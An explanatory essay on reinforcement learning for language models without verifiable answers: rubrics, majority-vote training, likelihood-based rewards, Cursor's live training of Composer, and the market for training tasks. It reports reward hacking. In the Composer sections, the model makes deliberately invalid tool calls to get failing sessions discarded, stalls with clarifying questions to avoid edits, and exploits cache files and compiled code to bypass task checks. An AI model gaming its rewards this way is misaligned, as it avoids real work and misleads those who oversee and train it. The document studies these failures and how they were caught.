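Models could write the rubrics about as well as doctors, but only when given a good answer to start from. Rubrics written without one were hardly better than comparing the attempt directly with the reference answer. The method therefore still needed expertise in the form of good answers, though a collection of these may be easier to find than a panel of doctors.

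Reward hacking is the known failure. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write fiction, using a fixed rubric to set the reward. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version did not improve steadily and levelled off within a few hundred steps. In their own method, a frozen copy of the original model judges attempts by comparing them in pairs instead of scoring them one by one. A new criterion is added to the rubric every 100 steps and counts for half of the reward, so the training objective keeps changing.

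With this method, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached a win rate of about 75%, as judged by GPT-5.2. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Training kept helping for much longer than it did with the fixed rubric, without a stronger judge, but the run was still about a tenth as long as R1-Zero's.

### Majority votes

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, trains a model by treating its most common answer to a question as correct. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each test question 64 times to find that answer. R-Zero used the same kind of vote on questions that a model had written, while TTRL used existing questions without their answers. AlphaProof's training on variants of a problem has a similar name, but it relies on a proof checker, which TTRL does not have.

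Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and a Llama model that had already learned from R1's solutions improved from 51.7% to 69.2%. The models also surpassed their own original majority vote, because the vote became more accurate as the models improved.

Part of this probably comes from drawing out abilities the model already had. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 73.0% on MATH-500, close to the 73.6% it had reached in the other experiment after training on a single problem.

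Like R-Zero, TTRL reinforces a wrong answer whenever it wins the vote. Some of the same researchers later examined the approach in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). They tried several rewards based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its answers, and with every one, performance rose at first and then fell. When it fell depended mostly on how often the original model's confident answers were correct, and adjusting the training settings did not prevent the collapse.

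Small sets of questions were safer. Consistent with this, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that collapse becomes more likely as the training set grows. The model may develop a preference for one format or number, which then earns reward on every question, while what it learns about a particular question earns reward only on that question. The paper also finds an opposite effect that can protect the model in some conditions. Because of the risk of collapse, votes are a doubtful way to train on a huge supply of unanswered questions, which is where a developer would most like to use them.

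Voting also requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same. Sixty-four legal opinions, for example, may all reach different conclusions, or reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons.

### Likelihood and shape

Three methods from 2026 avoid both votes and rubrics. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a model for answers to which a second model assigns high probability. The reward for each token is the logarithm of its probability under the second model. In tests on general requests, the trained models won 52.5–71.4% of comparisons with their starting versions, according to two AI judges.

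A control experiment makes the result less impressive. For one of the models, a second model with random weights still produced a win rate of 55.8%, compared with 70.0% for the best trained one. The reward also pulls the model towards whatever the second model would have written, so an unusual but correct idea would lose reward. This makes the method resemble distillation, and it offers little to a developer whose model is already the strongest. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no drift towards the second model's style, but they trained only small models and did not test long runs.

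Native Reasoning Training goes back to using reference answers but does not need a program to check the model's answers against them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, reward reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. An earlier method averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, and its training could collapse into trivial or empty reasoning. Most of these tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them, so they dominate the average.

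Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 99% and one, the crucial word, with 1%. If good reasoning raises the crucial word to 50%, the ordinary average rises only from 0.89 to 0.94. The geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities and takes the tenth root, rises from 0.63 to 0.92. Wang and colleagues use this mean or give extra weight to difficult tokens. They report better results on Llama and Mistral models than ordinary fine-tuning or the earlier methods. The method replaces the verifier, but training still required 200,000 questions with answers, and if an answer is wrong, the model learns to reason toward it.

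SARL ignores the content of the answer altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, split a model's reasoning into steps, group similar steps and draw a line between two groups whenever one follows the other. The reward is

C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often the neighbours of a group are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links between groups. If planning, calculating and checking are all linked, C and L are both 1 and the reward is 1. If the model only goes from planning to calculating to checking, C is 0, L is 4/3 and the reward is about 0.43. Nothing in the formula depends on whether any step is true.

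Even so, SARL raised Qwen3-4B's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.5 to 72.2. Training the same way but rewarding correct answers gave 71.7, and TTRL gave 71.1. These three very different rewards produced nearly the same improvement, again most likely because the model already had the ability. The paper also reports an average gain of 30.4% on WildBench, a test of open-ended requests. However, a model could earn full reward under SARL's formula by writing well-connected nonsense.

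### Law, strategy and writing

If skills learned in mathematics and code carried over fully to other tasks, developers would hardly need judges for those tasks. Whether they do matters in practice because open-ended work such as advice and writing makes up 56% of language model use, by one estimate that Motwani and colleagues cite. A clean test would be to train a model only on checkable tasks, then have experts compare its legal or strategic work with the original model's without knowing which model produced which.

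R1's published stages allow an approximate comparison for general requests. Its first run of reinforcement learning, before any reward for helpfulness, added about 6 points on AlpacaEval, while the final run, which included such rewards, added about 25. The first run's training therefore transferred to some extent, but rewarding helpfulness directly helped much more. However, AlpacaEval uses a model to judge answers, so part of the larger gain may come from a style that models rate highly.

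Transfer can be weak even between checkable subjects, as Tan and colleagues found with Qwen models trained on mathematics. Motwani and colleagues also cite evidence that the performance gap between checkable and open-ended work has widened as reinforcement learning has grown. Training with both verifiable rewards and rubrics may work better. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which the combination did better than either alone.

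DeepSeek's method should transfer most easily to fields where experts agree on what counts as a mistake, as mathematicians mostly do. Law partly meets this condition. A judge model can check whether a cited case exists and supports the claim, but lawyers may disagree about whether an argument would persuade a court. In strategy, a good plan can fail through bad luck, and results may take years, so even the first set of grades would be hard to collect. People can judge writing quickly, but their tastes differ, and a model trained on an average of those tastes may learn to produce writing that most readers find acceptable but few would choose.

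## Cursor's Composer: learning from users after release

None of the training described so far involved users of the finished model. Gwern thought OpenAI got little usable training data from giving customers access to its strongest model. Cursor has tried to show that customers can provide such data. It retrains Composer, the model behind the programming assistant in its code editor, on how users react to the model's work. Four Cursor staff members described the method in March 2026.

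### Accepting and rejecting suggestions

Cursor first tried this on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code. When the programmer types or moves the cursor, Tab may show a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor says the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a huge record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

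Cursor wanted Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer was likely enough to accept it. A suitable reward can teach this. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model then does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

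According to ZenML (2025), which keeps a database of commercial language model systems, the retrained Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Tab had apparently learned mainly to withhold bad suggestions rather than to write more good ones.

### A new version every five hours

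Composer does larger jobs, such as fixing a bug across several files, and can run commands on the user's computer. Developers usually train such models in simulated copies of a programmer's computer. But as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. A second model can play the user, but its mistakes then become part of the training. Cursor avoids this by learning from real users:

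1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model.
2. The editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Cursor turns the responses into rewards and updates the model's parameters.
4. It tests the new checkpoint to make sure the update has not made the model worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint and repeats the process.

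Each round takes about five hours, so the data comes from the current model or one very close to it. Training on older data can make the model overcorrect. Suppose users dislike Composer's long explanations, and an update makes them shorter. If Cursor then trained on the old sessions again, that data would still push the model towards shorter explanations, even if users were now happy with the length.

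A developer can partly correct for old data by weighting each session by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the old model was. But when sessions are long, these weights can become so uneven that a few sessions outweigh most of the others. For example, if the current model is 5% more likely to take each of 100 steps, the session's weight is 1.05^100, or about 130.

Jackson and colleagues also say that rewards from users are noisy, so training needs large batches. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 times, and the program can compare the attempts. A user normally sees only one attempt, so a good response may just mean that the request was easy.

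Detecting a small improvement from user feedback can take billions of tokens. Suppose a certain model behavior raises the share of edits that users keep from 70% to 71%. That difference is hard to tell from chance without about 17,000 sessions with the behavior and 17,000 without it, or 3.4 billion tokens at 100,000 tokens per session.

### What improved

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. The test covered users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model:

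| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, so a model can evidently learn something from users' reactions. The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting levels, the length of the test, the number of users or the margins of error. The changes are probably percentages of the old values, as the latency figure must be. If 10% of Composer's replies had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative drop of 3.13% would prevent about three such follow-ups per thousand replies.

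The results also do not show whether Composer became better at programming. Users may keep more edits because more of them are correct, or because the model now makes smaller and safer changes. Shorter waits could reduce complaints even if the code is no better. Cursor could help settle this by publishing scores on a fixed set of difficult problems from before and after the live training. It runs such tests in every round, but mentions them only as a safeguard against releasing a worse model.

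### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated rewards. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in the correct form. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a discarded session has no effect. A model with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average if it attempts the task. It can avoid that loss by making an invalid call, which gets the session discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these sessions and counting the invalid calls as failures.

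The other problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

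Both problems arose because the model could avoid a bad reward without doing the work. Programmers often want Tab to show nothing, but a Composer user has asked for something, so the reward also has to account for work the model avoids.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the model stops being useful. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. They add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. But the two failures happened because it did not, and the second was revealed only by separate monitoring.

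### Practice before release

Composer also gets extensive training in simulated environments before release. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, and it selects harder tasks more often later in training.

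Each simulated session runs on its own virtual machine, with tools that closely match the real product. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the match has to be very close because the model can sometimes detect a fake environment.

This training improved the model's score on CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the work of Cursor's engineers. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Not all of the 25-point gain over Kimi comes from reinforcement learning, since Cursor had also trained the model on more code.

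Some of the gain may come from learning to use Cursor's software, but the training also seems to have improved some general programming skills. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, Composer 2 scored 61.7, well above both Cursor's and Moonshot's figures for Kimi. The gain is less clear on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software problems in several programming languages. Composer 2 scored 73.7. Cursor measured Kimi at 65.1, but Moonshot had reported 73.0.

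Cursor also found that the average score and the best score among several attempts rose together. Cursor takes this as evidence against Yue and colleagues' view, since training seems to have both made Composer more reliable and widened the range of problems it could solve.

Real sessions inform this work even when Cursor does not use them as direct rewards, because they show which kinds of request are common and how vague they are. The typical CursorBench description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. The reference solution typically changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in those benchmarks.

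Cursor still had to create new tasks despite its large user base. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning. Cursor then selected and created harder ones as training continued, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and existing tests check the result.

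These tasks had their own loopholes. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature, which specifies how other code calls it. In another, it reconstructed part of a library from compiled Java code. Cursor used monitoring agents to find such shortcuts.

Gwern had expected an older model to supply its successor with solutions. Cursor also uses older versions of Composer to help build the practice environments, by having them install the software that a task needs and check that it runs.

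### Real problems without reliable verdicts

Deploying a model gives its developer a huge number of real problems, but users rarely confirm whether the model's answer was right. A programmer may keep an edit with a hidden bug, or delete a correct one after changing the plan. If a certain kind of bug is easy to miss, many users may keep it, and training will reinforce it, just as training reinforces bugs that weak software tests fail to catch.

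One CursorBench task shows how much work good grading can take. An engineer reported that a program had succeeded on its second and third attempts but still ended with a message that all three had failed. The logs also contained unrelated warnings. The cause was a bug in another tool, which had translated the program in a way that kept an old error in memory between attempts. A change that only hid the message might have looked like a fix. To grade such a task well, someone has to find the cause and decide what a real fix must do.

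A developer can sometimes recover this information from what happens later. If the programmer finishes the repair, the final code can serve as a reference, and a model can help write tests. But this takes extra work, and some of the final code will be wrong.

Feedback also takes longer to arrive as agents take on bigger jobs. Most Composer sessions are short enough that users respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of one edit.

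Longer jobs would also make it harder to train on data from the current model. If a job takes a day and Cursor releases a new checkpoint every five hours, Cursor will have replaced the model four times before the user can judge the result. Cursor could update the model less often, but it would then learn more slowly from users with shorter jobs.

### Whose conversations a company may use

Gwern noted that OpenAI did not train on business users' conversations unless they opted in, and he assumed that most users of its expensive o1-pro model were businesses. At the end of 2025, the three companies below had broadly similar terms:

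| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts and paid programming access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on conversations unless the user opts out | No training by default |
| Anthropic | May train on conversations if the user leaves the setting on | No training by default |
| Google | May use Gemini conversations to improve its models unless the user turns off the relevant setting | No training without permission |

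These terms can change, and Anthropic generally kept consumer conversations out of training until it revised its terms in 2025. Business accounts still matter because people use them for much of the long, specialised work that developers want models to learn, including work on private code and legal documents. That work is often confidential, so a company may refuse to let developers train on it even if doing so would improve the model.

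Jackson and colleagues do not say which customers' sessions they use. They are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A company may be more willing to give permission if only its own model learns from its work.

### Work that nobody can restart

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies are wasting their most valuable data. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and says this does almost nothing to improve them. Yet only real use shows how a particular organisation works and where the model goes wrong there.

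Patel thinks practice in simulations cannot replace this experience, because a task has to be easy to repeat as well as easy to check. A developer can give a thousand copies of a programming agent the same project and compare their attempts, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout. He thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using websites and applications than at programming, even though it is often easy to check whether they completed a purchase or booking.

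Developers can build copies of websites, and better programming models should make this cheaper. Patel sees no similar solution for running a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. Results can take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. He argues that models will have to learn such skills from a small amount of real experience, which they still do very badly when they learn by updating their parameters.

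In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) also expect experience to replace human data as the main source of progress. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions instead of relying mainly on people's judgements made before those consequences are known. Composer's live training does a little of this, since users keep or remove its edits after seeing them. But code is unusually well suited to this approach because many users make similar requests and respond quickly.

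Patel sees the same limitation in Tab. It can learn from 400 million daily requests because every user provides the same kind of feedback. A model learning how one company handles its accounts would have far fewer examples, and many of the lessons would not apply elsewhere.

Patel also gives the case against his view. A model may not need to change its parameters during a job if its context, the text available to it while it works, can hold everything relevant. An employee may need six months to become productive, but a model with enough context could read the records from those six months at once. Broad training on millions of tasks might also teach a model to plan, recover from mistakes and learn from unfamiliar information. Even if that training is inefficient, developers pay for it once and then use the model in billions of sessions.

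No experiment has settled either part of this reply. The weak transfer that Tan and colleagues found came from training on mathematics alone, so it is a poor guide to training on a very wide range of tasks. Patel calls this an open question. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse when contexts are longer than those they were trained on, and takes it as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

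Long contexts also take a lot of memory. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. If a job produced a million tokens a day, six months of work (125 working days) would need about 40 terabytes. Newer designs can reduce this greatly, and Patel doesn't think memory is the main obstacle. He objects that people learn by keeping useful lessons, not a record of everything they have seen.

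In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether learning on the job is so different from reinforcement learning. He thinks people are better than models at choosing what to learn from, which leaves open the possibility that models could improve at this.

Self-distillation is one way to keep the lessons from a long job. The model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher. The developer then trains the same model, without that context, to give each next token a probability similar to the teacher's. This provides a training signal for every token without a separate evaluation of the whole job, but it depends on the teacher having learned the right lessons.

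Cursor already uses a limited form of self-distillation. When Composer calls a tool that does not exist, Cursor adds a list of available tools to the context at that point. With the list in context, the model assigns more probability to a valid call, and training teaches it to do so without the list. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that self-distillation can speed up learning on the training subject while still letting the model forget other skills. Performance can also collapse in unfamiliar situations.

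Patel also suggests, more speculatively, that a model could build a simulation of its job and practise there. He points to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from two hours of play by also practising in imagined games. Software is a plausible next step because a model can copy a program and run it. A simulated court would be much harder to trust, since the model might learn arguments that persuade the simulated judge but not a real one.

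## The market for training tasks: why laboratories still buy new problems

Cursor keeps making new training tasks even though its users send it real requests all day. The largest laboratories also make their own tasks and buy others from outside companies. A laboratory that could improve its model just as much by training longer on old tasks would have little reason to pay for new ones, so these purchases are some evidence that the laboratories need new tasks.

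Most of this trade is private. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, nine on calls and nine in writing. The interviewees worked for sellers of training environments, for leading laboratories, or for newer and smaller ones. The sellers had an interest in describing demand as strong, but a researcher on the buying side gave the same price range.

### What the money buys

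An environment is the setting where a model works on a task, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. In a copy of Airbnb, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. In a copy of Excel, the model might have to build a table of revenue by region from raw data. A copied application can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often has only one task, because preparing a repository is fairly cheap.

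Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200–$2,000 each |
| Especially complex software tasks (rare) | about $20,000 each |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive use of a task or environment | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

The price for a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. If a copy is used for 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each task at a price of $20,000, or $1,500 at a price of $300,000. The buyer pays once and can reuse the copy for later models. When a model has mastered the existing tasks, the developer can write harder ones for the same copy, so most of the continuing expense is for new tasks.

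Laboratories also keep records of successful attempts and train later models on them, as Gwern expected. One seller says that laboratories behind the leaders rely on this more because imitation is easier to set up than large-scale reinforcement learning. But both groups still buy new tasks.

One reason laboratories still buy new problems may be that skills from one kind of task carry over only partly to others. Mathematics and code tasks came first, and one seller told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but help less with other work. Interviewees expected the most growth in coding and in office work such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes Chetan Rane, a product head at the data company Scale AI, who sees some generalisation from reinforcement learning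 but also "fundamental limitations". If he is right, a laboratory needs new tasks for every kind of work it wants its model to do, even if the model already does well on the old ones.

### Which tasks buyers want

Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never passes may be impossible, and buyers can't easily tell unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee still suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may become able to learn from the hardest ones after practising on the rest.

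A few dozen attempts are a rough test. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of no successes in 64 attempts, so a buyer using that test would reject about a quarter of such tasks. With 128 attempts, the chance falls to 8%.

A laboratory might discard a training task once its model's pass rate reaches about 70%. The model could still learn from the task, since most groups of attempts would include both successes and failures. The laboratory presumably drops it because a harder task offers more room for improvement for the same compute. A developer without harder tasks would do better to keep the old ones. Part of the demand for new tasks therefore comes from laboratories replacing tasks their models could still learn from.

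Interviewees consistently named protection against reward hacking as their top priority. It matters most for tasks with pass rates of 2–3%, where even rare false accepts do a lot of damage. One seller said it takes many rounds of revision to make a grader robust. A laboratory researcher complained that sellers often use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

This checking limits supply. Sellers can find experts fairly easily but struggle to supervise them, for example to make sure that contractors do not have a language model write the tasks. One founder said that the company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required quality. This is more direct evidence of a shortage than high prices, which may only reflect expensive labour.

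### Mechanize's calculation

How much a laboratory should pay depends on how much compute it will spend on the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked this out for Mechanize, a company that makes software engineering tasks for laboratories. They started from the length of one attempt. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified problem took about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they expected half a million tokens by the middle of 2026. With 64 attempts per task, and the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for its Grok 4 model, one training run would cost

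500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

A laboratory uses a task in several experiments and production runs. Assuming five uses, the total cost is $2,400. At the August 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens, five uses would cost $480 in total.

Some of these inputs are high. Erdil and colleagues say they took the figure of 64 attempts per question from DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero made 16, and the earlier DeepSeekMath made 64. With 16 attempts, the cost falls to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. They also used the price customers pay for tokens, which is well above the cost of producing them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If a similar ratio applied here, tokens priced at $2,400 would cost about $360 to produce.

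Their defence is that the laboratory could have sold the same computing capacity to customers. This is reasonable if capacity is scarce, and Anthropic says its customers want more than it can supply. But if some chips would otherwise sit idle, the lower figure is closer to the true cost.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that a laboratory spending $2,400 to train on a task would be foolish to save money on the task itself. They compare paying $100 for such a task to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They treat data and compute as complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

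Suppose a laboratory buys tasks for $100 each and spends $2,400 on compute to train on each one, but faults in the tasks waste half of that compute. It must then buy two tasks and spend $5,000 in total to get $2,400 of useful training. A task without faults would provide the same amount for $2,400 plus its purchase price, so the laboratory should be willing to pay up to $2,600 for it. If compute cost only $480 per task, the limit would be $680. A good task is therefore worth more as training becomes more expensive, even if it is no harder to make.

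The argument sets an upper limit on what a laboratory should pay for a task, but a good task may cost far less. If a model can write a sound task or repair a faulty one for $50, the laboratory gets the same benefit for much less money. In the Arctic-SWE study, a model strengthened the tests of nearly 5,000 tasks. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in persuading laboratories to pay for carefully made tasks, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs making them.

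### Did prices rise as predicted?

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their main models. They expected buyers to move away from tasks that programs generate or low-paid contractors produce in bulk, and towards tasks that full-time experts spend months developing. An AI researcher in the online debate about training environments agreed with the direction, but thought they had overstated the average price by perhaps ten times or more. He put compute at roughly $10 to $1,000 per hard software task.

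The interviews took place about halfway through that year. The usual price range of $200 to $2,000 was below the forecast, although its upper end was close. Nobody appears to have published a comparable range for American laboratories since, so it is unclear whether prices later reached the forecast.

Prices from China are newer, but they are for recordings of people's work rather than finished tasks. In November 2026, 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛*, an article about the boom in data companies, put the price of one record of a user's actions at 1,000–3,000 yuan, or roughly $150–$440. A complete recording of a piece of work could fetch about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500. A founder with a profitable AI application was tempted when a friend at DeepSeek suggested selling such data instead. A recording shows how somebody did a job, but a developer has to add a grader to turn it into a task.

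Total spending has grown. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures from The Information on Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% came from companies that build foundation models. By June, its monthly revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion. Much of this revenue pays for experts to judge models' answers, so it does not measure spending on tasks alone.

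Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Laboratories have evidently not abandoned contract labour, though many of Mercor's contractors are lawyers, doctors and researchers, not the low-paid workers that Mechanize had in mind. Mercor is also moving into training environments. In July it bought Deeptune, a firm that specialises in them (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

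Scale AI's work has shifted in the same direction. Rane told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that reinforcement learning was part of more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. That share could have risen without any increase in spending, because Scale lost a lot of business after Meta took a large stake in it in 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale because they did not want Meta to see what data they requested.

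The prediction that buyers would become choosier has held up better. According to 硅星人Pro, Chinese laboratories now calculate the return on the data they buy, run ablations (training with and without a dataset to see what it adds), and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. But developers still generate tasks automatically, and Cursor increased its synthetic tasks 25-fold for Composer 2.5.

### Selling the same tasks to China

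Chinese laboratories buy training tasks even though they could distil a stronger American model, which costs much less than reinforcement learning. In November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk identified at least nine American data companies that sell to them. One of these, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China.

ChinaTalk puts the sales at roughly $500 million a year, but this figure is uncertain. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces it to an August Forbes article, which got it from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers the six largest Chinese laboratories and all kinds of data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that there is no separate estimate for reinforcement learning environments.

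The laboratories' choice of products may be more informative than the total. They reportedly ask for the exact products that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought, because these have already been tested and repaired. A first version may have bugs or a grader that rewards the wrong thing, and finding this out uses a lot of compute, so buyers are paying partly for trial and error that others have already done. An American laboratory can pay four or five times the price for exclusive use, but the seller can still apply what it has learned when it builds something similar for another customer.

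It also suggests that good tasks are useful to more than one model, at least for a while. ChinaTalk notes that an environment loses value as models improve, so a seller wants to reach as many customers as possible before then. A second sale costs the seller almost nothing. If tasks were useful only at one precise level of ability, laboratories with weaker models would have less reason to want the leaders' tasks.

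Chinese laboratories probably buy tasks to go beyond what they can copy, or to improve at work where they lack good examples. These purchases do not show that imitation is a poor substitute for tasks. ChinaTalk reports that reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in Mistral Large 4, a French model, while imitation seemed to contribute more to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6.

### Models that help build the tasks

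If models could make good tasks on their own, laboratories would need to buy little except computing power, and the market for tasks would be evidence only of a temporary shortage. Research systems such as Absolute Zero already generate tasks, and industry automates parts of task creation.

For code, the process starts with changes that programmers have made to real projects. SWE-rebench, a set of Python tasks, started with about 450,000 proposed changes from GitHub and kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project, and each task then had to pass the standard check with the original fix. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the proposed changes. SemiAnalysis, which describes the process, expects that leading laboratories do much the same. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

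Automation makes such tasks cheap, but it needs records of real work to start from, and developers have already used much of the public supply. ChinaTalk says data companies spend huge sums on other businesses' private code, including the bugs and the engineers' fixes. SemiAnalysis believes that some buyers acquire failed start-ups just for their code. Private code is also useful because a model is less likely to have seen the fix during pre-training.

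NVIDIA reports that the reinforcement learning for its open model Nemotron 3 Super used 21 verifiers and 37 datasets. It produced about 1.2 million rollouts, an average of some 32,000 per dataset. R1-Zero's training produced over 5 million rollouts on five kinds of problem. NVIDIA therefore spread its training over many more sources, though these counts don't show which model used more compute, because rollouts can differ greatly in length.

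In the same guide, NVIDIA advises developers who have few real examples to have models write task variants, unusual cases and expected outputs, and then to filter them. It warns that synthetic data is "not ground truth" and recommends keeping a small set of high-quality human examples, removing duplicates and looking at failures before training. It also recommends running the grader on 50 to 100 outputs and comparing its scores with the developers' own judgement. Under this advice, models do most of the writing, and people mainly decide what counts as a good result.

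Mercor also seems to be combining the two. According to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), the company says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. That salary figure presumably excludes payments to contractors, and Mercor does not say how much of the AI spending goes into building tasks.

It is hard to say how soon models might do without this help. The researcher who doubted Mechanize's prices expected them to take over the work gradually rather than all at once. In 2025 he guessed, with many reservations, that they might be able to build good new kinds of environment mostly by themselves in about three years. A year later, ChinaTalk suggested, as an opinion rather than a test result, that developers might soon do just as well having GPT-6 Astra build an environment for practising slides as buying one. Slides are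 a familiar product, though, and the habits and exceptions of a particular business may be much harder for a model to reproduce.

### A small part of the budget

Laboratories spend far more on compute than on tasks. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. The Information said Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion on environments, which would be about 8% of the yearly spending on that compute at the same rate. The real share could be quite different, since the $1 billion was only under discussion. Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure in 2025 was $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

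Nearly all the money goes on compute. The small share spent on tasks could support Gwern's view, or it could mean that sellers can't make good tasks fast enough, as some of them told Barber and Denain. Tasks can also be necessary even if they cost much less than compute. At $1,000 each, a million tasks would cost a laboratory $1 billion. Training on each of them five times would cost another $2.4 billion by Mechanize's calculation, but that compute would be of little use without the tasks.

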